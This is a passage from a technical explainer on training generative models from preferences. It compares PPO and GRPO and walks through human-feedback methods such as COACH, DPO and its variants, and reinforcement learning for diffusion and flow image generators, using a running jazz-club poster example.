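The main drawback is that each prompt now needs several outputs, and a small group gives only a rough estimate of the average. With the jazz club's original policy, the mean of four posters typically misses the true average of 0.7 by about 0.39. With 64 outputs, as DeepSeek used for each maths question, the typical error would be about 0.10. If every poster in a group is the same, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. This would happen in about 7% of groups of four.

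GRPO also doesn't assign separate credit to the parts of an output. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that it differs from PPO only in how it calculates the advantage, and that it normally gives every token in an output the same advantage. In the three-sentence blurb, the cliché would get as much credit as the sentence that made up for it. Good sentences still become more likely over many samples, because they turn up more often in blurbs that score above average, but it takes more samples to separate them from the sentences around them.

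### When is a critic worth having?

Wei, Pu and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave the two methods the same objective and varied the number of outputs in each update. PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew.

| Task | Smaller batches | Largest batches |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9–2.7 points (4 and 16 outputs) | GRPO ahead or level (1,024 and 4,096) |
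| Tasks in a computer terminal | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points (128 and 512) | Level (2,048) |

The reason is that a larger batch reduces noise but not systematic errors. PPO's critic also reduces noise, which matters most when there are few samples, but it can introduce systematic errors. GRPO has no critic, so it benefits more from a large batch. Consistent with this explanation, the versions of PPO that relied most on the critic's intermediate predictions were the first to lose their lead.

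The critic could also save more computing time than it used. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 outputs per update matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the GPU-hours (91 compared with 342). With 2,048 outputs, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing. The terminal results come from only one training run per setting, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

None of these tasks involved taste, and the critics had information that would be hard to provide for a task that did. In the maths runs, the critic had the correct answer and a worked solution, and in the terminal runs it had the tests that would decide the reward. A critic for short stories would have no equivalent, so it would probably be less useful. A critic still seems most worth trying when outputs are long and each one takes a lot of compute to produce or score, for example when a generative reward model writes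 a page of analysis about every story. When outputs are short and scoring takes little compute, generating larger groups makes more sense.

In 2026, critic-free methods are the usual choice in open-source work. Wei, Pu and colleagues date the change to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. DeepSeek had already used GRPO in 2024 to align DeepSeek-V3 with human preferences, so its use isn't limited to maths. But *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still describes PPO as the principal algorithm for RLHF, and several research groups have recently returned to using critics. The two approaches also overlap, since GRPO takes its clipped objective from PPO.

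### Using people's reactions directly

In the methods described so far, a reward model gives feedback in place of people while the policy trains. In some older systems, a person watched a robot or a simulated character as it learned. The person reacted, usually by pressing a button for good or bad, and the system's designers had to decide how to interpret a button press.

TAMER, a system that Knox and Stone (2009) describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treats the score as a reward to maximise. It learns to predict a person's feedback on each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Unlike most reinforcement learning, it doesn't add up future rewards, because the person should already have taken the consequences into account. For that reason, Knox and Stone say the feedback isn't an exact substitute for an ordinary reward.

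Later papers classify TAMER in different ways. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a replacement for the reward, while *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* says that it treats feedback as the value of an action under a fixed ideal policy. On either reading, the feedback for an action should not depend on how the learner usually behaves. Knox and Stone themselves suspected that it does, with trainers raising their standards as the learner improves.

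MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog's behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. Their average rating of the first step in that round was:

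| Earlier behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had seen the dog do worse therefore praised the same step that the others criticised. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback is closer to an advantage than to a reward.

The results fit that description only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of about zero, but people gave it −18.3. Perhaps they compared the dog with what they thought it should have learned by then. The experiment shows clearly that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but it doesn't establish that people judge behaviour against the learner's current average.

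Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, puts the person's feedback f directly into the policy gradient in place of the advantage:

change in weights ∝ f · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here a is the action and s is the situation in which the learner took it. The person does the critic's job, so the system needs neither a critic nor a reward model.

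The poster example shows why this kind of feedback should change during training. B's advantage is 0.3 at first, because the average score is 0.7. When the policy reaches its ideal probabilities, the average is 1.35 and B's advantage is −0.35. A trainer who praises B early and criticises it later is therefore giving COACH the right signal. The same feedback would be contradictory if it were treated as a fixed score for B.

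MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several skills. Praise also sometimes caused TAMER to unlearn a behaviour. After many strong rewards had taught the robot to stay still near a ball, a single weaker reward for staying still lowered the predicted score, and the robot moved off. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the comparison probably favours COACH.

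A test with simulated feedback gave a similar result. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), a version of COACH learned a simple grid task whether the feedback represented a reward, an advantage or the right action. TAMER did badly with rewards and had trouble with advantages, although it had worked well with advantages in earlier experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks.

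A person can't react to the hundreds of thousands of outputs in a modern training run, so most systems now use a reward model trained on people's judgements. But the experiment with the dog is still relevant to how developers collect those judgements. If people rate posters one at a time while the model improves, a "good" from the first week may not mean the same as a "good" from the last. Asking them to compare two posters should reduce this problem.

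### Joining preferences to an actor-critic method

Preferences can also train the actor without a reward model while a critic learns from ordinary rewards. Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA), which Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the policy's own probabilities to predict which of two actions a person will prefer:

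P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = π(a₁|s)^α / ( π(a₁|s)^α + π(a₂|s)^α )

Training adjusts the policy until these predictions match the preferences. The parameter α sets how strongly a difference in the policy's probabilities counts as a preference.

If the system also receives numerical rewards, DFA can make its own preference pairs. It takes a situation from its stored experience and pairs the action taken there with the action taken in the most similar stored situation. The critic estimates the total reward that would follow each action, and DFA treats the action with the higher estimate as the preferred one. DFA can then use the same loss for these pairs and for pairs that people have judged.

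Khorasani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, DFA reaches the same policy as soft actor-critic, an established method that maximises reward while keeping some randomness in the policy. The main condition is that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each action's score equal to its true long-term value. With α at 1, DFA would give the jazz club's posters probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The ideal policy with a KL penalty gave 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, because the penalty kept it closer to a reference model that mostly made A. DFA has no reference model, so how often each poster was originally made doesn't affect its probabilities.

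On six simulated control tasks, DFA matched or beat soft actor-critic and usually learned more smoothly. It also learned a grid game from preferences alone, and did better there than PPO with a learned reward model.

All the preferences in these experiments were simulated. In the main grid test, each label was the majority vote of 500 simulated judges. If 60% of judges prefer one option, a majority of 500 will almost always prefer it too, so the labels contained very little noise. The researchers report the same pattern with smaller panels, but DFA has not yet been tested on the kind of disagreement found among designers.

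## How does direct preference optimisation manage without a reward model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the policy itself as the reward model. An output scores highly if the policy is more likely to produce it than the reference model is, and training adjusts the policy until these scores fit people's choices. With enough of the right data, this leads to the same ideal policy as two-stage training. DPO can fail in several ways when the data has gaps, and researchers have designed many variants to fix particular faults.

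### From the ideal policy to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the ideal policy for the shared objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Two-stage training estimates the reward r and then looks for π*. DPO solves the same equation for the reward instead. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives:

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

Rearranging this gives the reward:

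r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

This doesn't look useful yet, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output and nobody can calculate it. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two outputs' scores. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the output, so the last term is the same for both outputs and cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

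The logistic function σ turns this difference into the probability that a person prefers y₁. Nobody knows the ideal policy, so DPO puts the policy in training, π, in its place. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's actual choice, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the ordinary reward model loss, with β log( π / π_ref ) in place of a network's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, written r̂(x, y). The margin is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's.

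The jazz club's posters provide a check. With β at 1, the ideal policy should give back the true scores:

| Poster | Reference probability | Ideal probability | Implicit reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.03 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.03 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.97 | 2 |

B's implicit reward is 1 above A's, and C's is 2 above A's, as they should be. Every implicit reward is 1.03 too low because it leaves out β log Z(x), but adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the ideal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO and two-stage training have the same best policy even if people's choices don't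 follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as some finite set of scores fits the choices best.

A developer needs only a set of preference pairs, the policy and the reference model. Ideally, the reference model generated the outputs in the pairs. If another model did, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model to imitate the preferred outputs, so that it resembles that model. According to Lambert, developers can halve peak memory use by calculating the reference model's probabilities before training starts. A language model can calculate the probability of a whole text exactly, but most image generators can't do this for an image, so Diffusion-DPO and similar methods approximate it.

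### What each training step does

For one preference pair, a training step changes the policy's weights like this:

change in weights ∝ β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

The square brackets contain the direction that makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The σ term is a weight equal to the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that a person would prefer the loser. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the weight is 0.5 for every pair. After that, like the push on a reward model's scores, it shrinks as the winner's implicit reward rises above the loser's and grows if it falls below.

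The weight therefore lets training settle where the votes on each side balance. Without it, if 88% of people preferred C to A, the votes for C would always outweigh those for A by 0.88 to 0.12, and A's probability would keep falling towards zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they left the weight out.

### Outputs that nobody compared

Suppose people compare only posters A and B, and 73% prefer B. The loss depends only on the ratio between those two posters' probabilities, and it is lowest when B is 1.63 times as likely as A. All of these policies therefore fit the data equally well:

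| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

If C were an unreadable poster, the last policy would be a disaster, but its loss would be just as low.

Two-stage training has no judgements of C either, but it samples posters from the policy during training. If C became common, the reward model would have to score it and the KL penalty would rise. The penalty is 0.10 for the middle policy and 1.16 for the last one. DPO never calculates this penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint is only implicit in the use of the reference model and acts only on outputs that appear in the pairs.

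In practice, C's probability after training depends on the network. If each poster's probability came from its own number, training on A and B would leave C at about 0.20. In a real network the same weights affect every output, so training on some outputs also changes the probabilities of others.

### Labels without noise

The parameter β sets how far the policy has to move to produce a given margin. To put C ahead of A by 2, the ratio of their probabilities has to grow 7.4 times when β is 1, and about 485 million times when β is 0.1. Over 210 tokens, the larger increase requires raising the probability of each token by only 10%. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, provided the margin is finite.

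If everyone prefers C to A, the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets, and the best policy never produces A, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that small samples can look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer C, three voters will all pick C about half the time. Many datasets have only one vote per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous.

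The researchers showed the effect with three possible outputs and one vote on each pair, which put the outputs in a clear order. The model trained with DPO ended up producing the top output every time, at every penalty strength they tried.

A reward model has the same problem in theory, because the scores that best fit unanimous pairs are also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models avoid it in practice by fitting the labels imperfectly. Their scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect in the second stage. DPO has no second stage, so it lacks this accidental protection.

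Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). Instead of a Bradley-Terry score, which can grow without limit, IPO maximises the probability of beating an output from a fixed comparison policy, minus the usual KL penalty. That probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always matters. The resulting loss gives the policy a target to hit:

L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2β) )², where h = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

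The quantity h is DPO's margin before multiplying by β. With β at 1, training raises h to 0.5 for a unanimous pair and then stops. When votes conflict, it settles at their average. For a single pair of outputs, the two losses lead to these values of h:

| Share preferring the winner | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 |

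IPO still responds to the size of the majority, but its response differs little between 95% and 100%. Its inventors show that it too fails to determine the probabilities of outputs that nobody compared. They tested it only on toy problems with three or four outputs.

Another remedy is to soften the labels. Replacing a label of 1 with 0.9 lowers DPO's best margin from infinity to 2.2. If several people judged each pair, the developer can use their vote shares as soft labels. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) also assume that the true share differs from the observed share q in whichever direction increases the policy's current loss. They allow an error of up to √(ρ·q(1 − q)), where ρ sets the amount of caution. With ρ at 0.1, a 4–1 vote counts as if only 67% preferred the winner, which roughly halves the margin. A 3–2 vote has no lasting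 effect, because the range includes an even split. This suits panels of designers, who often split 3–2. But the method allows no error for a unanimous vote, so with one vote per pair it is ordinary DPO unless the developer also softens the labels.

### When the preferred output becomes less likely

The loss falls when the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser, even if both become less likely. Suppose people preferred C to A, and training changed the probabilities of posters A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. C was less than half as likely as A and is now twice as likely, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. But the club now gets C half as often as before and usually gets B, which nobody judged.

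Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They showed it by training three language models, on one prompt at a time, to prefer one single-word answer to another. When the smallest model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. In other cases the change was harmless. An 8-billion-parameter model that learned to prefer "Yes" to "No" almost stopped answering "Yes", partly because it switched to lower-case "yes".

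Displacement happens because similar outputs share much of the network's internal representation, so lowering the loser's probability also lowers the winner's. If each output's probability came from its own separate number, displacement couldn't happen, because every step would raise the winner's number and lower the loser's. Razin, Malladi and colleagues used this to build a similarity score for preference pairs, which identified the pairs that caused most of the displacement.

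When they trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, displacement lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented this, and worked better than adding an imitation term that directly raises the winner's probability. IPO didn't prevent displacement in their single-word tests.

For subjective quality, removing similar pairs could also remove useful comparisons. Two versions of a poster that differ only in headline colour might cause displacement, but comparing them isolates a question of taste. The researchers tested only text, and Lambert says the practical impact of displacement isn't well understood. It seems sensible to track the winners' probabilities during training as well as the margin.

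### Learning from single likes and dislikes

DPO needs two outputs for the same prompt, while many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one output. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, learns from such ratings. It borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. The loss for one output is:

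L_KTO = λ_D · ( 1 − σ( r̂(x, y) − βz₀ ) ) if the person liked it

L_KTO = λ_U · ( 1 − σ( βz₀ − r̂(x, y) ) ) if the person disliked it

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. A liked output has to gain more probability than outputs in general, so making everything in the batch more likely does not help. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of likes and dislikes. With 100 likes and 1,000 dislikes, the researchers recommend giving each like 10 to 15 times the weight of a dislike.

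KTO also treats surprising labels differently from DPO. If the policy strongly favours the output that a person rejected, DPO gives that pair nearly the maximum weight, whereas KTO nearly ignores an output whose label strongly contradicts its implicit reward. This protects the policy from careless ratings, but it could also cause KTO to ignore an unusual design that people like.

On one set of conversations, Ethayarajh and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with good answers from the data. The KTO model won 65% of the time and the DPO model 60%. When KTO was trained on only one output per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, it still won 63% of the time. The margins of error were nearly four points each way, so the test shows KTO can keep up with DPO on less data, but not that it is clearly better.

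The researchers also argue that KTO handles contradictory votes better, because DPO can favour the minority's choice. With the posters, if 60% of people prefer C to A and β is 1, DPO's best policy still makes A more often than C. DPO does raise C relative to A, but the reference model made A two and a half times as often as C, and the KL penalty preserves part of that difference. Two-stage training with the same objective would give the same result, so it is due more to the penalty than to a fault in DPO.

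KTO is the natural choice when a developer has only likes and dislikes. Comparisons are safer for a developer collecting new data, because strict raters and rising standards distort them less.

### Training without a reference model

DPO normally follows a round of imitation training and needs the reference model's probability for every output. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine imitation and preference training in one stage without a reference model. They had noticed that a model trained only to imitate the winners also became more likely to produce the losers, since the two were similar in kind. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) therefore adds a penalty to the imitation loss:

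L_ORPO = −log P(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log( odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x) ) ), where odds = P / (1 − P)

P is the geometric mean of the output's token probabilities, so a long text doesn't automatically get a lower P than a short one. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares losses of this kind, calls this a form of length normalisation. If P is 0.5 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser, their odds are 1 and 0.67, and the penalty is 0.51 before it is multiplied by λ. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so most of the loss comes from imitation.

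The imitation term also counteracts displacement, because it directly raises the winner's probability. But it trains the model to imitate the winner even when that is only the better of two poor posters, which is a drawback for matters of taste. ORPO has still proved useful in design, where Apple has used it to train interface generators.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, removes the reference model but keeps a loss close to DPO's. It mainly addresses length. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so if the policy makes every token 1% more likely, a text of 300 tokens gains three times as much reward as one of 100. A long winner can therefore build up a large margin from tiny changes. SimPO uses the average per token instead:

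L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens, and γ is the margin by which the winner should lead. Suppose the winning story has 100 tokens and a total log probability of −100, while the losing story has 300 tokens and a total of −270. The winner is far more probable, but its average log probability per token is −1.0, against −0.9 for the loser, so SimPO would treat the policy as favouring the loser. β only scales these averages and doesn't set a KL penalty. Nothing else in the formula ties the policy to its starting point, so the developer has to limit the change through the learning rate and the length of training.

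Tests of these variants often disagree. Hong and colleagues found that a model with 2.7 billion parameters followed instructions much better when trained with ORPO than with DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that ORPO did worse than DPO on school maths but better on a set of reasoning problems. None of these tests measures taste. Lambert considers the algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data, which is a good reason to begin with plain DPO and change the loss only to fix an observed fault.

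### Fresh outputs and the range between the two routes

Another fix is to change the training data rather than the loss. In ordinary offline DPO, the pairs come from an earlier version of the policy or from another model, so they may contain few outputs like those the policy now produces. In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy generates new pairs, someone judges them, and DPO trains the policy on them. Online DPO does the same for every batch.

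Fresh pairs let judges compare outputs that nobody had compared before. If the policy makes poster C 20% of the time, about a third of its pairs will set C against a different poster. If training has accidentally made B dominant, B will appear in most pairs, and judges can say whether they prefer it to the alternatives. But an output with a probability of 1% would appear in only about 2% of pairs, so the policy will get little feedback on styles it rarely produces.

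People can't judge every batch in a long training run, so most online methods use a model as the judge. The methods Winata and colleagues list include online AI feedback, in which another language model picks the better output, and self-rewarding training, in which the policy judges its own outputs.

Online pairs also change the result of IPO training. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), minimising the IPO loss on such pairs amounts to self-play, in which the policy competes against itself until it reaches a Nash equilibrium. Ignoring the KL penalty, no other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. Such a policy exists even when preferences form a cycle, which no single set of scores can represent. If poster A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all equally often, the equilibrium policy makes each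 poster a third of the time.

A hybrid of the two routes trains a reward model on people's choices, then uses it to label new pairs of outputs for training with a direct loss. Lambert's example is discriminator-guided DPO (D2PO), in which a reward model regularly labels newly generated outputs. The hybrid uses a reward model but no critic, advantage or policy gradient.

| Method | Source of the outputs | Judge during training | Update |
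|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed dataset | None (people judged beforehand) | Direct loss |
| Iterative or online DPO | Current policy | People or a language model | Direct loss |
| Hybrid | Current policy | Reward model | Direct loss |
| PPO or GRPO | Current policy | Reward model | Policy gradient |

In the hybrid, a reward model that scores C at 2 and A at 0 will pick C every time, which brings back the problem of labels without noise. The developer can avoid this by turning the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, as Kim and colleagues suggest, and using the result, 0.88, as a soft label. If the fresh pairs cover all three posters, the direct loss then leads to the same ideal policy as reinforcement learning on the same scores, though any mistakes in the scores carry over too.

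DPO spread quickly after 2023 because it made preference training easy to try. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. In October 2025, Kim and colleagues described iterative DPO as increasingly common in practice. Open-source reinforcement learning in 2026 usually uses GRPO or similar methods, but direct losses are still used, as in the online DPO runs of *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Lambert expects investment in reinforcement learning for reasoning models to bring more preference training back to reinforcement learning.

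## How are the methods adapted to image generators?

Most image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. This makes it very hard to calculate the probability of a finished image, which both reinforcement learning and DPO need. Developers can avoid this calculation by treating each step as an action, sending the reward model's gradient back through the steps, putting a substitute for the probability into DPO's loss, or adding noise to finished images and training the generator on the noisy versions.

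### Why an image's probability is hard to compute

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the result as a gradual refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. Flow models, the type behind most recent generators, work in a similar way. Their training mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

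x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

The mixture is the image at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network takes the mixture and the prompt c as input and predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀, which points from the image towards the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards, often in 20 to 50 steps.

A diffusion model can reach the same poster by countless routes through noisy pictures, and the poster's probability is the total over all of them:

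p(x₀|c) = ∫ p(x₀, x₁, …, x_T | c) dx₁ … dx_T

T is the number of steps. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that this integral has no known closed form. A flow model usually adds no randomness after the starting noise, so only one route leads to each image. But the image's probability then depends on how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space along that route, which takes a lot of computation to work out.

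### Treating each step as an action

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the integral by treating every denoising step as a separate action. One step of a diffusion model is a random draw from a bell curve:

x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, c, t) + σ_t · z

The network predicts the centre μ_θ, σ_t sets the width of the curve, and z is fresh noise. The probability of a single step is easy to calculate, because it depends only on how far from the centre the draw landed. Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) puts these probabilities into the ordinary policy gradient:

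change in weights ∝ A · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

Suppose one number in the jazz club's poster sets the brightness of a spotlight. At one step the network predicts 0.50 and the random draw gives 0.58. Training then moves the prediction towards 0.58 if the finished poster scores above average, and away from it if the poster scores below average.

DDPO has no critic. It computes the advantage A by subtracting a running average of the prompt's scores from each image's score, then dividing the result by the scores' standard deviation. It can reuse a batch with PPO's clipping, though Black and colleagues needed a clipping range of 0.0001, compared with the usual 0.2. The reward can be any function that returns a number, and one of theirs was file size. Sampling takes the most compute. Each of their batches contained 256 images with 50 denoising steps per image, so the model ran 12,800 steps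 before the first update.

Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 for aesthetic quality, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward and prompts that named common animals. The model shifted from realistic pictures to artistic drawings, even for animals and objects that weren't in the training prompts. For the prompt "wolf", the average score of 50 images rose from 5.95 to 6.63. This shows that DDPO can raise a score, but the score came from the same predictor that supplied the reward.

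DPOK, from the same month, adds a KL penalty. The divergence between two models' finished images runs into the same integral, so Fan and colleagues use an upper bound, which is the sum of the divergences at each step. For two bell curves of equal width, each of these is simple:

KL at one step = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²)

The penalty is therefore the squared distance between the two models' predictions, scaled by the noise. Fan and colleagues found that, with ImageReward as the reward, DPOK generally produced higher-quality images than supervised training weighted by the same reward.

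### Adding randomness to a flow model

Policy gradients learn from random variation, but a flow model always turns the same starting noise into the same image. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replace the sampler during training with a random one that, in theory, produces the same distribution of images:

x_next = x_t + [ v_θ + (σ_t² / 2t) · ε̂ ] · Δt + σ_t · √|Δt| · z

The term ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t) · v_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture. Δt is negative because t runs from 1 down to 0, so the extra term removes a little more noise than usual and the last term replaces it with fresh noise. Each step is then a draw from a bell curve, as in DDPO. GRPO can compare a group of images for the same prompt and give every step of an image the same advantage.

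Adding too little noise slowed learning, and adding too much spoiled the images so badly that training failed. Liu and colleagues also cut the number of steps used to generate each image from 40 to 10 during training, while keeping 40 for normal use. The training images were rougher, but training ran more than four times as fast and reached the same reward.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters, had a LAION aesthetic score of 5.39. It was then trained on three different rewards and scored again.

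| Reward used in training | Aesthetic score with KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, colours and positions | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| Correct text in the image | 5.32 | 5.13 |
| PickScore (learned from people's choices) | 5.92 | 6.15 |

Training on checkable qualities made the images slightly less attractive by this measure, while training on PickScore made them more so. The model without a penalty scored highest, but it used only one style and produced nearly the same picture from different starting noise. The aesthetic predictor scores images one at a time, so its scores don't reflect this loss of variety. Liu and colleagues also suspect that PickScore overlaps with their quality measures, which makes the rise to 5.92 weaker evidence than a human comparison would be.

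### A critic for unfinished images

A critic could identify which steps improved the picture. *VGGRPO* (2026) gives the usual reason for leaving it out, which is that the critic would have to evaluate a full image or video at every step, so training it would take a lot of computation and be unstable. Earlier critics for image generators reconstructed a clean picture from the noisy one and passed it to an image scorer. In the early steps, these reconstructions are blurry and unlike the images the scorer was trained on.

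*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) instead turns a copy of the generator into the critic. The copy can already process noisy images, so it can predict the final score directly from them. The critic trains alone briefly before PPO trains both networks. Calculating the critic's predictions took 10 seconds, compared with 28 to 35 seconds for critics built on image scorers.

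With the same number of generated images, this version of PPO beat GRPO on both generators tested. The lead was about 1% to 4% on the learned preference scores, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. It was larger on some checkable tasks, such as placing the right objects in the picture, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.64 with PPO and 0.59 with GRPO. The critic can also steer the generator without further training, because its gradient shows how to change a noisy picture to raise the predicted score.

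### Sending the reward gradient back through the steps

Policy gradients use only the reward model's final number. But most image scorers are neural networks, so they can also show how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. The chain rule connects that information to the generator's weights θ:

∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂x₀) · (∂x₀/∂θ)

The first factor comes from the reward model, and the second is calculated backwards through the denoising steps. A single image then gives a detailed direction for improvement, whereas DDPO has to estimate one from many random variations. The calculation uses more memory because it needs the network's intermediate results from every step. Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients partly to avoid this memory use, and also because long chains of gradients can become numerically unstable.

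Reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward in 2023, shortens the chain. The sampler runs without storing anything until a randomly chosen late step. The model then jumps straight to an estimate of the finished image, and the gradient passes back through that jump alone. For a flow model, the jump is:

x̂₀ = x_t − t · v_θ(x_t, c, t)

ReFL has to use a late denoising step because earlier image estimates are too blurry to score reliably. In the original human evaluation, ReFL did better than the other fine-tuning methods Xu and colleagues tried.

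Clark, Vicol and colleagues published direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT) later in 2023. They showed that the gradient can pass through the whole chain of steps if the computer recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them and trains only a small set of added weights. A variant called DRaFT-K needs less computation because it goes back through only the last K steps, and K can be as low as 1. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DRaFT reached higher LAION aesthetic scores than reinforcement learning did, although here too the same predictor provided both the training reward and the evaluation score.

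These methods work only when the reward has a usable gradient. A human vote doesn't have one, and neither does a judge that writes its verdict in words. *CoCA* (2025) lists restricted reward design and heavy memory use as the methods' main drawbacks. The methods also don't suit a model that designs web pages by writing code, since no gradient passes from the screenshot back through the browser to the choice of tokens.

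### Putting a substitute into DPO

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced in November 2023, replaces an image's probability with a measure of how well the model can remove noise from it. Let e(x) be the squared error when a model predicts the noise that someone has added to image x. The loss for a winner x_w and a loser x_l is:

L = −log σ( −B · [ (e_θ(x_w) − e_ref(x_w)) − (e_θ(x_l) − e_ref(x_l)) ] )

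The number B combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The loss comes from an upper bound on DPO's loss over whole routes, plus an approximation that replaces the model's own routes with randomly added noise.

Suppose the reference model's error is 0.100 on both posters and B is 1,000. If training lowers the error on the winner to 0.099 and raises it on the loser to 0.102, the margin is 3 and the predicted chance of the person's choice is 95%, so very small changes in error are enough for a confident prediction. The margin can also grow when the model gets worse at producing both posters, which is the image version of likelihood displacement. For example, errors of 0.110 on the winner and 0.120 on the loser would give a margin of 10.

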